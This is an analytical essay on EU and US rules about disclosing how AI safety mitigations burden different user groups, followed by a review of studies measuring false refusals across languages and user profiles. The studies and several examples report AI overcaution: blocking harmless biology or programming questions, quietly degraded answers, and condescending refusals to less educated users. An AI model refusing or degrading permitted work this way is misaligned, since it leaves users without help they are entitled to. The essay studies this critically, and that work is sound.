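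Companies that build on a model have a better argument for getting refusal figures than the public does. Under Article 53, the information they receive must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A firm that sells a revision app to medical students could reasonably argue that it lacks this understanding if nobody has told it that a classifier will block one pharmacology question in twenty. The model's provider could reply that the classifier is part of its service, not the model, or that the rate is a trade secret, which the article also protects. The form doesn't help the firm much, because the fields for such customers cover things like licences, intended uses and technical requirements.

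### The most capable models

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk. They must carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. Annex XI requires them to document their evaluation results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and changes to the model such as alignment training. The same confidentiality rules apply to this material.

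Unequal refusals don't seem to qualify as a systemic risk under these duties. The definition includes negative effects on public health and fundamental rights, and a classifier that kept refusing health questions in Arabic might well have such effects. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and much weaker models refuse harmless questions too. One could argue that these capabilities are the reason companies put their strictest classifiers on their strongest models, but that seems a stretch. The Code of Practice is written with other dangers in mind, and the four it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

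The Code's safety and security chapter contains the most demanding disclosure duty considered here, though the European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must list the topics on which the model should refuse requests, reproduce the system prompt and give all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations.

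The Code's term "limitations" seems not to cover harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. Its own example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot, which is a limit on how well the mitigation protects people rather than an effect on harmless users. The Code also uses "safety margin" to mean the caution a company builds into its decision that a risk is acceptable, whereas Anthropic's safety margin is a band of blocked requests. A company could therefore explain its safety margin in full to the AI Office without saying how many harmless requests it blocks.

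The Model Report does have to compare the model's systemic risk when mitigations are in place to its risk when testers have drawn out everything it can do. This resembles the with-and-without comparisons in Anthropic's card, except that it covers only risk. A company could also run harmless requests through both configurations and report the increase in refusals beside the reduction in risk, but the Code doesn't require that.

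Labs have to publish little of this. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. A refusal rate for Hindi speakers would be hard to justify as necessary for assessing or reducing that risk.

Outside evaluators may have a better chance of publishing figures on how mitigations affect different groups. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the access rules and publish their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with both versions could give each one the same harmless questions in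 ten languages and compare how often each one refuses. But the access is meant for monitoring systemic risk, and each company writes its own selection criteria, so an evaluator who wants to count refusals might be turned down. The comparison could also miss the effect of classifiers that run outside the model. A company doesn't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

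### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation described above and any additional information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, and the provider faces fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

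That could give officials a way to obtain some of the missing figures. If the AI Office doubted that a biology classifier was strong enough, it could ask for test results at several thresholds. The results would probably show how often the classifier blocked harmless requests at each threshold, though perhaps not for each group of users, because engineers normally consider both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones when they choose a threshold. Officials would find it harder to justify asking only for the rate of blocked harmless requests, since the Act doesn't require companies to keep that rate low or equal across groups.

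The Commission can also amend Annexes XI and XII in response to technological developments. These annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model. The Commission could add refusal costs by language without a new law, as long as neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents member governments, objected within three months. The change would give regulators and business customers the figures, but it would not require labs to publish them, because Article 53, not the annexes, determines who sees the documentation.

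No technical standard is likely to fill the gap soon. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code instead. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code doesn't give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

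### Why reporting by group stops at high-risk systems

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover the system's performance for particular groups of people "on which the system is intended to be used". Annex IV requires the maker to document accuracy for such groups, possible discriminatory effects and any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. The clause on trade-offs is the closest the Act comes to requiring makers to explain a safeguard's drawbacks, but it covers the maker's decisions, so a written explanation without any measured rates might satisfy it.

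These rules don't apply to a chatbot's refusals as such, mainly because whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose. The rules cover AI that serves as a safety component in certain products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines "performance" as the ability to achieve that purpose. A general assistant that a company offers for writing, coding and homework isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about a job application.

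The words "on which" narrow the rule further. A recruiter is the user of recruitment software, but the software is used on applicants. If the model refuses a recruiter's harmless question, the refusal burdens the recruiter, but applicants are the group that matters most under Article 13.

A mitigation can still come within these rules if it makes a high-risk product perform worse for some groups. For example, a software firm might sell a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on a model with a biology classifier. Virologists' CVs keep triggering the classifier, which sends them to a weaker model. As a result, the tool assesses only 80% of virologists correctly, compared with 90% of other applicants. Because the firm intends the tool to be used on both groups, it would have a strong reason to report the gap to employers who buy the tool. The firm might not know the cause, but Article 25 requires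 suppliers to makers of high-risk systems, including model suppliers, to agree in writing to provide the information those makers need.

None of these rules applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed purposes, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said one of its main reasons was that technical standards were late. The Omnibus did not change Articles 13, 53 and 55 or the list in Annex XI.

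### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would cover Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The AI Office can order such a company to provide access to its system, explain how it works, keep data and admit inspectors. It can impose fines and, for continued obstruction, add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions on breaches. However, these powers only enforce duties already in the Act, and for an ordinary chatbot those don't include measuring refusals.

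The EU also made it easier for companies to check for unequal treatment. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system or model to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must protect the data, may not pass it to anyone else and must delete it afterwards. The article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

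Article 4a also forbids using sensitive data when other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. If a company can learn what it needs by sending the same invented questions under different names, as OpenAI did in its fairness study, it is not allowed to use real users' ethnicity. A company generally doesn't need Article 4a to use data on language, profession or product, because the law doesn't class these as sensitive. The groups in Anthropic's test of harmless requests aren't sensitive categories either, so the limits on sensitive data don't explain why its card combines the seven languages.

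Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also given companies a new reason to block requests by prohibiting AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if they can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. The EU's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters and limits on use.

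The EU also lists work that should remain lawful, including medical simulations, mammograms, clothing try-on tools and nude art that doesn't realistically depict identifiable people. An overcautious filter is therefore most likely to block legitimate requests from doctors, retailers and artists. The law penalises a company whose filter misses too much, but doesn't require it to count how many of these requests the filter wrongly stops. This gives a cautious company a reason to block more than it needs to. The ban may still be justified, and the EU describes it as closely tailored, but companies won't have to publish anything that would let outsiders check whether their filters are closely tailored too.

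### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires companies to publish more than the EU's AI Act does. A company that releases a new frontier model must put a transparency report on its website with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks, including how they apply mitigations.

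The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Blocking homework questions falls far below that threshold. A developer must list the languages its model supports, but it needn't publish how often the model refuses harmless requests in each one. The developer can also redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety.

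Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, is about severe harm from the most advanced models and how developers guard against it.

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress could override one. If a court or Congress removed California's law, the public would lose a right to information about catastrophic risks, but labs' duties to report by group wouldn't change, because the law doesn't require them to disclose refusal rates.

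### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The closest existing duty is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 15 requires services that moderate content to publish regular reports on their use of automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Under Article 42, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. Readers can therefore compare a safety measure's reported error rates across languages.

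The EU's Digital Omnibus covers AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms or search engines, and it makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining them. Even so, Articles 15 and 42 of the Act would fit a chatbot badly. The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, so an input classifier that blocks a user's question might qualify, but an output classifier that cuts off the model's own answer probably wouldn't. It is also hard to see how a fallback that quietly lowers the quality of an answer would count as an error.

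Platforms at first chose their own formats for the reports, which made the figures hard to compare. The Commission adopted common templates in November 2024, and platforms have had to collect data for them since July 2025. Even with the templates, the figures are comparable only if every platform counts errors the same way, and "error rate" can mean several things.

Suppose people write 50,000 harmless posts in one language, and an automated filter removes 1,000 posts, of which 100 were harmless. Twenty-five people appeal, and 20 of them win. If the platform checks all the removals, it finds that 10% were wrong. If it counts only the removals it reversed, the rate is 2%. If it reports the share of appeals that succeeded, the rate is 80%. The refusal cost is the share of harmless posts that were removed, 100 out of 50,000 or 0.2%, which none of these rates measures.

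The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between groups. If speakers of another language faced the same filter but appealed half as often, with the same rate of success, the platform would reverse only 1% of removals in their language. The filter would seem to make half as many mistakes in their language, but only because they appealed less. A law that extended this kind of reporting to chatbots would have to specify the denominator as well as the groups.

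The groups would also have to be chosen carefully. The EU has 24 official languages, but a breakdown by those languages would leave out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, and it couldn't separate dialects. It would also match poorly with what companies now test. Of the seven languages in Anthropic's test of harmless requests, only English and French are official EU languages.

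## Three positions on reporting costs by group

No law requires AI companies to publish how much their safety mitigations burden each group of users, so companies decide what to report. They could publish a curve for every mitigation and every group. They could instead publish only pooled figures, and keep the detail inside the company or share it with a regulator. A middle option is to publish figures for a short list of groups and the few mitigations that burden users most, and let outsiders check those figures.

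Nobody seems to have defended any of these policies in full. The arguments for them come mostly from people writing about narrower subjects, such as face recognition, hidden safeguards or tests of weapons knowledge. Many of these writers accept a premise that supports one of the policies without calling for the policy itself.

### Publish every curve

The main reason to publish figures by group is that averages can hide harm to a few people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a system gets all 90 of group A's test items right and all 10 of group B's wrong. The system scores 90% overall but is useless to group B.

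Averages can hide refusals in the same way. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's early sessions involved a fallback, yet *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from about 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered with independent testing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that safety evaluations that don't break down results by demographic group will miss the communities that models protect least.

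*Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, questions the argument that the problem will fade as companies get better at aligning their models. Companies usually train for average user preference or compliance with rules, and the average can improve while the worst-served group falls further behind.

Supporters of full publication also need a reason to report each mitigation separately, since a user who gets no answer may not care which layer blocked it. Barocas and colleagues give one, using face recognition as an example. A system has to detect a face before it can identify it, so a test that uses only photographs in which the detector has already found a face misses every error the detector makes. Similarly, a refusal test that leaves out the classifiers, as Anthropic's test of harmless requests does, misses the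 requests they wrongly block. Engineers can also use separate figures to find what to fix. If a classifier is blocking medical questions in Hindi, for example, further training of the model itself won't help.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, apply similar reasoning to languages. They compare models with and without their safety training so that they don't attribute, for example, a model's weaker Korean to that training. They conclude that safety training usually reduces helpfulness more for people who write in other languages than for people who write in English. They urge developers to consider this loss in every language a model is meant to support, but they don't ask developers to publish it.

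Another premise is that people can't contest a mitigation's effect on them if they don't know about it. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open language models, objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development because it could weaken the model's answers in his field without his knowing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics could press Anthropic to end the secrecy only because its system card had disclosed the safeguard.

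Lambert's complaint was narrower than the premise, though. He found the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He wanted users to know when a safeguard affected them, and an on-screen notice is enough for that. But to complain that the system diverts virologists ten times as often as chemists, a virologist would need the rates for both groups, which a notice doesn't provide. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), who introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to "pursue remedies".

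The last premise is that readers can't see what else a company could have chosen if it reports a mitigation at only one level of strictness. In the two-group example, a company that used the strict setting could truthfully report 99% coverage and a 6% refusal cost for group B. Readers would also need the figures for the loose setting to see that the last four percentage points of coverage made B's cost six times as high. When Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Without a curve showing results across settings, nobody outside the company could tell how many more to expect, or how much risk a looser setting would have carried.

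### How close existing proposals come

Nobody appears to have proposed publishing a cost curve for every mitigation and every group. Mitchell and colleagues came closest, years before companies added safety classifiers to chatbots. They wanted developers to report results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women, and to explain their choice of threshold. They also suggested that a digital card should ideally include a slider for viewing results at other thresholds.

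One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards covers a moderation classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card compares the classifier's performance on comments that mention different identities, and an early version of the classifier did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Neither sample card has the slider, however. The other card, for a system that detects smiles, gives every error rate at a single threshold. The toxicity card reports how well the classifier separates toxic comments from harmless ones across all thresholds, so it can't show how a stricter threshold would harm anyone. Mitchell and colleagues also had single models in mind, not products with several overlapping safeguards.

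Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" for any generative system that a company deploys or compares with others. The company would have to publish refusal rates by group, list its mitigations, explain how it measured their trade-offs, and state whether the results describe the model alone or the product with its safeguards. The company could still fill in every field without showing how much each mitigation adds to a group's refusals. Their sample card for an invented chatbot lists three safety layers but gives one refusal gap for all of them together.

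Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, want evaluators to report two error rates for each language and dialect: the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged and the share of harmful messages missed. The main figure would be the gap between the best-served and worst-served communities. Two of the three work for a company that builds such safety systems, and they say its products should face the same test. But they would test each system at only one stated setting, so the results would not show how each group's error rates change with the setting.

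Other proposals concern the risks that mitigations reduce. For example, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that AI companies describe their mitigations for each category of harmful output and analyse how well those mitigations work. Such reports would group mitigations by the harm they target, not by the users they affect.

### Publish pooled figures and keep the detail private

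The case for pooled figures starts with how harmful misuse could be. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked nearly every biology question because misuse in such a field "could potentially be catastrophic", though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The company argues that harmless and harmful work can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants a weapon can present a dangerous task as this kind of research.

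Anthropic also explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On that comparison, biologists lost little, because they would not have had Fable 5 during the delay anyway, and people in other fields got the model sooner.

The benefit of a safety margin can far outweigh the time it wastes. Suppose a wider margin causes a million extra blocks and each one wastes ten minutes, for a total of about 167,000 hours, or 19 years. If the same margin lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 100 lives on average, and few people would give that up to save the time.

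But this is an argument for strict safeguards, and a company can have strict safeguards and still publish how often they block virologists. A defender of pooled figures also has to argue that publishing figures for each group would weaken the safeguards. One could make a political argument for this. Virologists who read that a classifier blocks 40% of their harmless requests know they are affected and can organise. People whom the same classifier saves from an attack will probably never find out. A company that publishes figures for each group may therefore hear mostly from those who want the classifier loosened, even if it's set correctly.

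A more practical objection is that classifiers change too often for a system card to stay accurate. Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity classifier three weeks after it released Fable 5 and a new biology classifier within two months. Some changes came sooner. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker one. By the time he published his article, the same question got a normal answer. Curves measured before launch would have described safeguards that users no longer faced.

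Companies can revise their cards, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Vladimirova and colleagues want companies to keep testing after release and publish the changes, but they concede that reports like theirs can't fully keep up with safety layers that change quickly or without notice. A company would also have to remeasure every group each time it changed a safety layer, which might discourage it from making small improvements.

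Small samples could also mislead readers. If a test has few prompts for each group, some group will come last by chance, and readers may take its score as evidence of discrimination. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same 10% error rate in ten languages and evaluators test each with 100 cases, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average. They conclude that evaluators should use larger samples and report the gap to expect from chance, not that they should keep the results private. But a company that can't afford larger samples could cite this calculation as a reason to delay reporting.

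The remaining premise is that publishing detail helps attackers. Curves by language and subject could show an attacker where a classifier is loosest and so where to start. Anthropic relies partly on making a successful jailbreak expensive and laborious, so anything that saves attackers effort weakens the defence. It doesn't claim that its classifiers are impossible to beat. Neither of Anthropic's posts argues against publishing costs by group, though. They defend a wide safety margin, and the company has disclosed that this margin blocks harmless requests.

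A company that shares the detail with a regulator can let an outsider check its figures without helping attackers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends a similar division for dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to give approved government bodies their results from before and after mitigation, and disclose a minimum to the public.

Such a regulator might not examine how safeguards burden users unless the law required it. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's old and new cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Their finding is useful, but it doesn't show how often the new classifier interrupts a programmer's harmless debugging. If the company keeps the details to itself, users lack even this kind of outside check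 and have to trust the company's own account of whom the safeguards burden.

### Publish a short list and let outsiders check it

Someone can accept that averages hide harm and still think a full set of curves would be mostly noise. Six mitigations, 20 groups and five settings make 600 figures. If each had a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, about 30 would look unusual even if the company treated every group alike. The company could instead report two mitigations, perhaps the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, at two settings for six groups, perhaps clinicians, life scientists, security professionals and speakers of three languages. That would make 24 figures, about one of which would look unusual by luck.

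Barocas and colleagues give this approach its best support. They distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible differences, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and try to rule out other explanations. If a classifier blocks more requests in Arabic, but the Arabic prompts also contain more questions about drugs, a confirmatory test would have to separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. Barocas and colleagues think such tests are most feasible for a few especially important groups, and they regard most well-known evaluations by group as exploratory.

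The company would also have to choose its list of groups before seeing any results. Otherwise it could test 20 groups and publish only the six with the smallest costs. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that companies could game their card by choosing favourable prompts, and they ask companies to register their pass marks in advance or justify them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

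The best existing template is a checklist for reporting tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) produced it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the checklist, a company should state how many questions it used, which safety mitigations were active, how uncertain the results are, what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered that condition in advance. It should also describe any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

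The checklist covers dangerous capabilities, not costs or groups of users, but most of its questions would also apply to a table of refusal costs. For example, if a table showed that a classifier blocks 4% of nurses' harmless questions, readers would want to know how many questions the company tested, who judged them harmless and which other safeguards were on. Outsiders can also use the checklist to assess a company's work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports published before the checklist existed with its recommendations, partly to find out which ones are hard to follow.

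To address the worry about attackers, McCaslin and colleagues also propose that a company give any detail too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. A company could publish the refusal rate for each listed group and let the outside body confirm the prompts and thresholds behind it. This would combine the strengths of outside evaluators and developers. Barocas and colleagues note that readers may trust outside evaluators more, but that outsiders usually see only a system's inputs and outputs, while the developers know how its parts fit together.

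A short list of groups doesn't show effects on groups that aren't on it. Barocas and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a well-known study in which commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women in general or darker-skinned people in general. Listing only women and darker-skinned people as separate groups would have understated the problem.

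A company also can't know which mitigations burden users most, or which groups they burden, until it has measured many of them, so it would have to run a broad private survey before writing the short list. Barocas and colleagues suggest a sensible order, in which exploratory tests help to design the confirmatory ones. But a company that has already surveyed every group knows which entries would embarrass it and could leave them out. Fixing the list in advance would offer little protection unless the outside body saw the survey and had a say in the list.

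### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether mitigations cost some groups more than others. If the costs are roughly equal, each group can learn nearly everything it needs to know from a pooled figure, and there is little reason to report them by group.

Even if costs are unequal, a company may not be able to measure them for each mitigation and each group. Full publication requires reliable figures for hundreds of combinations, while a short list requires them only for the combinations with the best data. If even those figures are unreliable, publishing them may mislead readers.

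Publication could backfire if companies tune their safeguards to the published groups and neglect everyone else, or if attackers learn where to probe. The risk could vary by mitigation, since a curve for a biological weapons classifier might reveal far more of value to attackers than one for a filter on crude jokes.

Mitchell et al. and Barocas et al. cite clinical trials as a precedent for reporting by subgroup, because the US Food and Drug Administration requires results by sex, race and age. The case for similar tables in system cards is stronger if those breakdowns have improved treatment, but if they have mostly produced small samples and false leads, a short list looks wiser than a full set of curves.

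People could agree on all four answers and still hold different values about how much extra burden on a small group is acceptable for a given gain in safety. In the two-group example, the strict setting causes about 240 extra blocks for each extra catch, and 5,000 of the 9,500 extra blocks fall on group B. Someone who cares only about totals would use the figure of 240. Someone who thinks it's worse to burden people who already bear more might count each of B's blocks twice, which raises the figure to about 360. A third person might hold that no group should lose more than 5% of its harmless requests, and would reject the strict setting because B loses 6%.

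These views lead to different decisions mainly when the stakes are moderate. For biological weapons or crude jokes, the choice of setting would be the same even if each block of a user in B counted ten times as much. For something like help with petty fraud, the weight given to B could change the choice. A company can sometimes reduce the conflict by giving members of B verified access with looser safeguards, but those who can't qualify would still be blocked as often as before.

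## Whether mitigations cost some groups more than others

Most published comparisons have found unequal refusals or unequal answer quality, but few show that a safety mitigation caused the gap, because few test the same model with and without the mitigation. The definition of a group also varies between studies. Some compare users by the language they write in or the background they mention, while others compare requests about different people, governments or fields of work.

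### Safety training in six languages

The best evidence concerns language. Yoon and colleagues compared four models with publicly available weights to copies that lacked the safety training. Both versions answered harmless prompts that might set off a crude safeguard, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The researchers took 100 English prompts from each of three collections and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 prompts including the English originals. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read each pair of answers in both orders and judged which was more helpful. The researchers measured the loss of helpfulness from safety training in each language by, roughly, how often the judge preferred the copy without it.

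| Model | Cost in English | Mean cost in the other languages | Gap in points | Gap between answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B (without Korean) | 57.4% | 47.9% | −9.5 | −6.0 |

On Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, people who write in other languages lose more than English speakers. Part of the gap arises because the judge tends to score longer answers higher, but most of it remains when the two answers are about the same length. On Llama-3.3 the average gap is too small to distinguish from zero, and on Qwen3 English speakers lose the most.

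A cost below 50% means the judge usually preferred the released version. Gemma-3's safety-trained answers won most comparisons in every language, but by much less outside English. Removing the safety training also made the copies slightly worse at ordinary tasks, which lowers all the costs, so the gaps between languages are more informative than the costs themselves.

Some of the losses are outright refusals. On the hardest of the three collections, Gemma-3 refused 22% of the prompts in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese, while the copy without safety training refused none. A system card that reported refusals by group would contain figures very similar to these, which give absolute refusal rates for each group under one mitigation. With 100 prompts per language, chance could explain the difference between English and Korean, but it is very unlikely to explain the one between English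 and Vietnamese.

Other losses involve no refusal. On an easier collection, Gemma-3 refused 1% of the prompts in English and 6% in Korean, yet the cost was 7.5% in English and 33% in Korean. Five more refusals per hundred prompts can't account for a gap of more than 25 points. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable steps or covered more of the subject. The difference can be small. When asked how to test security cameras, one released model listed ten checks and its copy listed 14, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. A user might never notice such a difference but would easily notice an hour of refused questions, and the cost figure combines both kinds of loss.

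Yoon and colleagues also measured how much safety training protects people in each language by counting unsafe answers to harmful prompts with and without it. They describe a "double penalty" for languages in which the training protects people less than in English and costs them more. On Llama-3.3, for example, safety training cut unsafe answers by 18 percentage points in Arabic and 23 in English, while the cost was 54.7% in Arabic and 50.1% in English.

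They say that in most of the non-English languages, users bear a higher cost and get less protection than in English. But their published rates show this for only nine of the 20 combinations of model and language, and in some of those the loss of protection is slight. On Gemma-3, for example, no language gets more than about two points less protection than English. The higher cost outside English is well supported for that model, but the weaker protection is not.

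The researchers argue that Qwen3's safeguards fail to engage in languages other than English, so those users get more helpful answers and more dangerous ones. Their data support a milder claim, that the safeguards are weaker in Korean but still have a large effect. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3 refused 17% of the hardest harmless prompts in English but only 9% in Korean, which fits their argument. On harmful prompts, though, safety training still cut unsafe answers by 65 points in Korean, compared with 72 in English.

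The researchers ran two checks to see whether the way they made the copies could explain the whole pattern. In the first, they gave both versions 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any safeguard. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 10.9 points to about zero on Qwen2.5, and from 19.3 to 6.2 on Gemma-3. So safeguards seem to explain nearly all of the gap on Qwen2.5, but about a third of the gap on Gemma-3 may have some other cause.

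For the second check, the researchers trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. Both copies were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, plus 20,000 more ordinary instructions for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The loss from the safety examples was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages (Korean is missing because the small models wrote broken Korean). English speakers lost the most, as they did with the released Qwen3. That match is reassuring about the method, but Qwen3 is the exception among the four models. The researchers did not repeat the training check on Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, which provide the evidence that speakers of other languages lose more.

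The judge, GPT-5-mini, seems reliable enough. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. When neither the speaker nor GPT-5-mini called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

This study separates the effects of safety training from a model's prior weakness in a language better than any other study discussed here, but its scope is narrow. Researchers can make such copies only of models whose weights are public, so the results don't cover Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. They also don't cover classifiers or fallback. The prompts are translations of English test questions, which may differ a good deal from what people in Hanoi or Cairo ask.

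### Languages in which a model refuses less

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also refused more in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave it 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for…", in English and again in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of them (3.4%) in English and none in Swahili. Of those refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

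The researchers call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral, but that is debatable. A sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" prompts a generalisation, and GPT-5.2's completions contained a stereotype more than 40% of the time in both languages. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the model shouldn't finish such sentences, in which case the 169 refusals would be correct and the Swahili answers would be the mistake. On race and ethnicity, the model stereotyped in 51% of its Swahili completions and 39% of its English ones, though the refusals, which contain no stereotypes, may account for part of that difference.

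This experiment compares languages but doesn't isolate the effect of a mitigation, because nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-5.2 without its safety training. Machine translation also garbled some of the Swahili prompts, including the word for Sikh, and the mention of a group can't trigger a refusal if the model doesn't recognise it. But a few garbled words can't explain why the model refused nothing in 4,900 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that refusals depend on particular English words rather than the meaning of the sentence.

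Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, found something similar when they asked nine models to rewrite hate speech politely while keeping its meaning. The models mostly refused less often in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean than in English. The texts in each language came from different collections, so the English ones may have been more offensive. But when the researchers translated English texts into Chinese before asking for the rewrites, the rate of false refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Because the content stayed the same, the change of language must account for most of that drop.

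One explanation fits most of these results. If a company trains its safeguards mainly on English examples, they will trigger mainly in English, so English speakers will have more harmless requests refused. If it extends them to many languages without equally good examples of harmless requests in each, they will trigger in all of those languages but less accurately outside English. GPT-5.2 looks like the first case, and Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 look like the second. Nobody has shown this directly, since the companies don't publish their safety data. Whatever the cause, readers can't assume that English speakers always have fewer harmless requests refused. A company would have to measure each model, because the results for one may not hold for its successor.

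### What users say about themselves

Researchers can also look for unequal treatment by keeping the question the same and changing only the description of the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Some biographies described people with little formal education or imperfect English. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3.

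Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users on a test of common misconceptions. Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when given no user biography. The refusal rates of GPT-4 and Llama 3 hardly changed. Some of Claude's refusals were condescending. In one, it declined because a question's technical terms seemed to lie outside the user's "life experiences in your small village".

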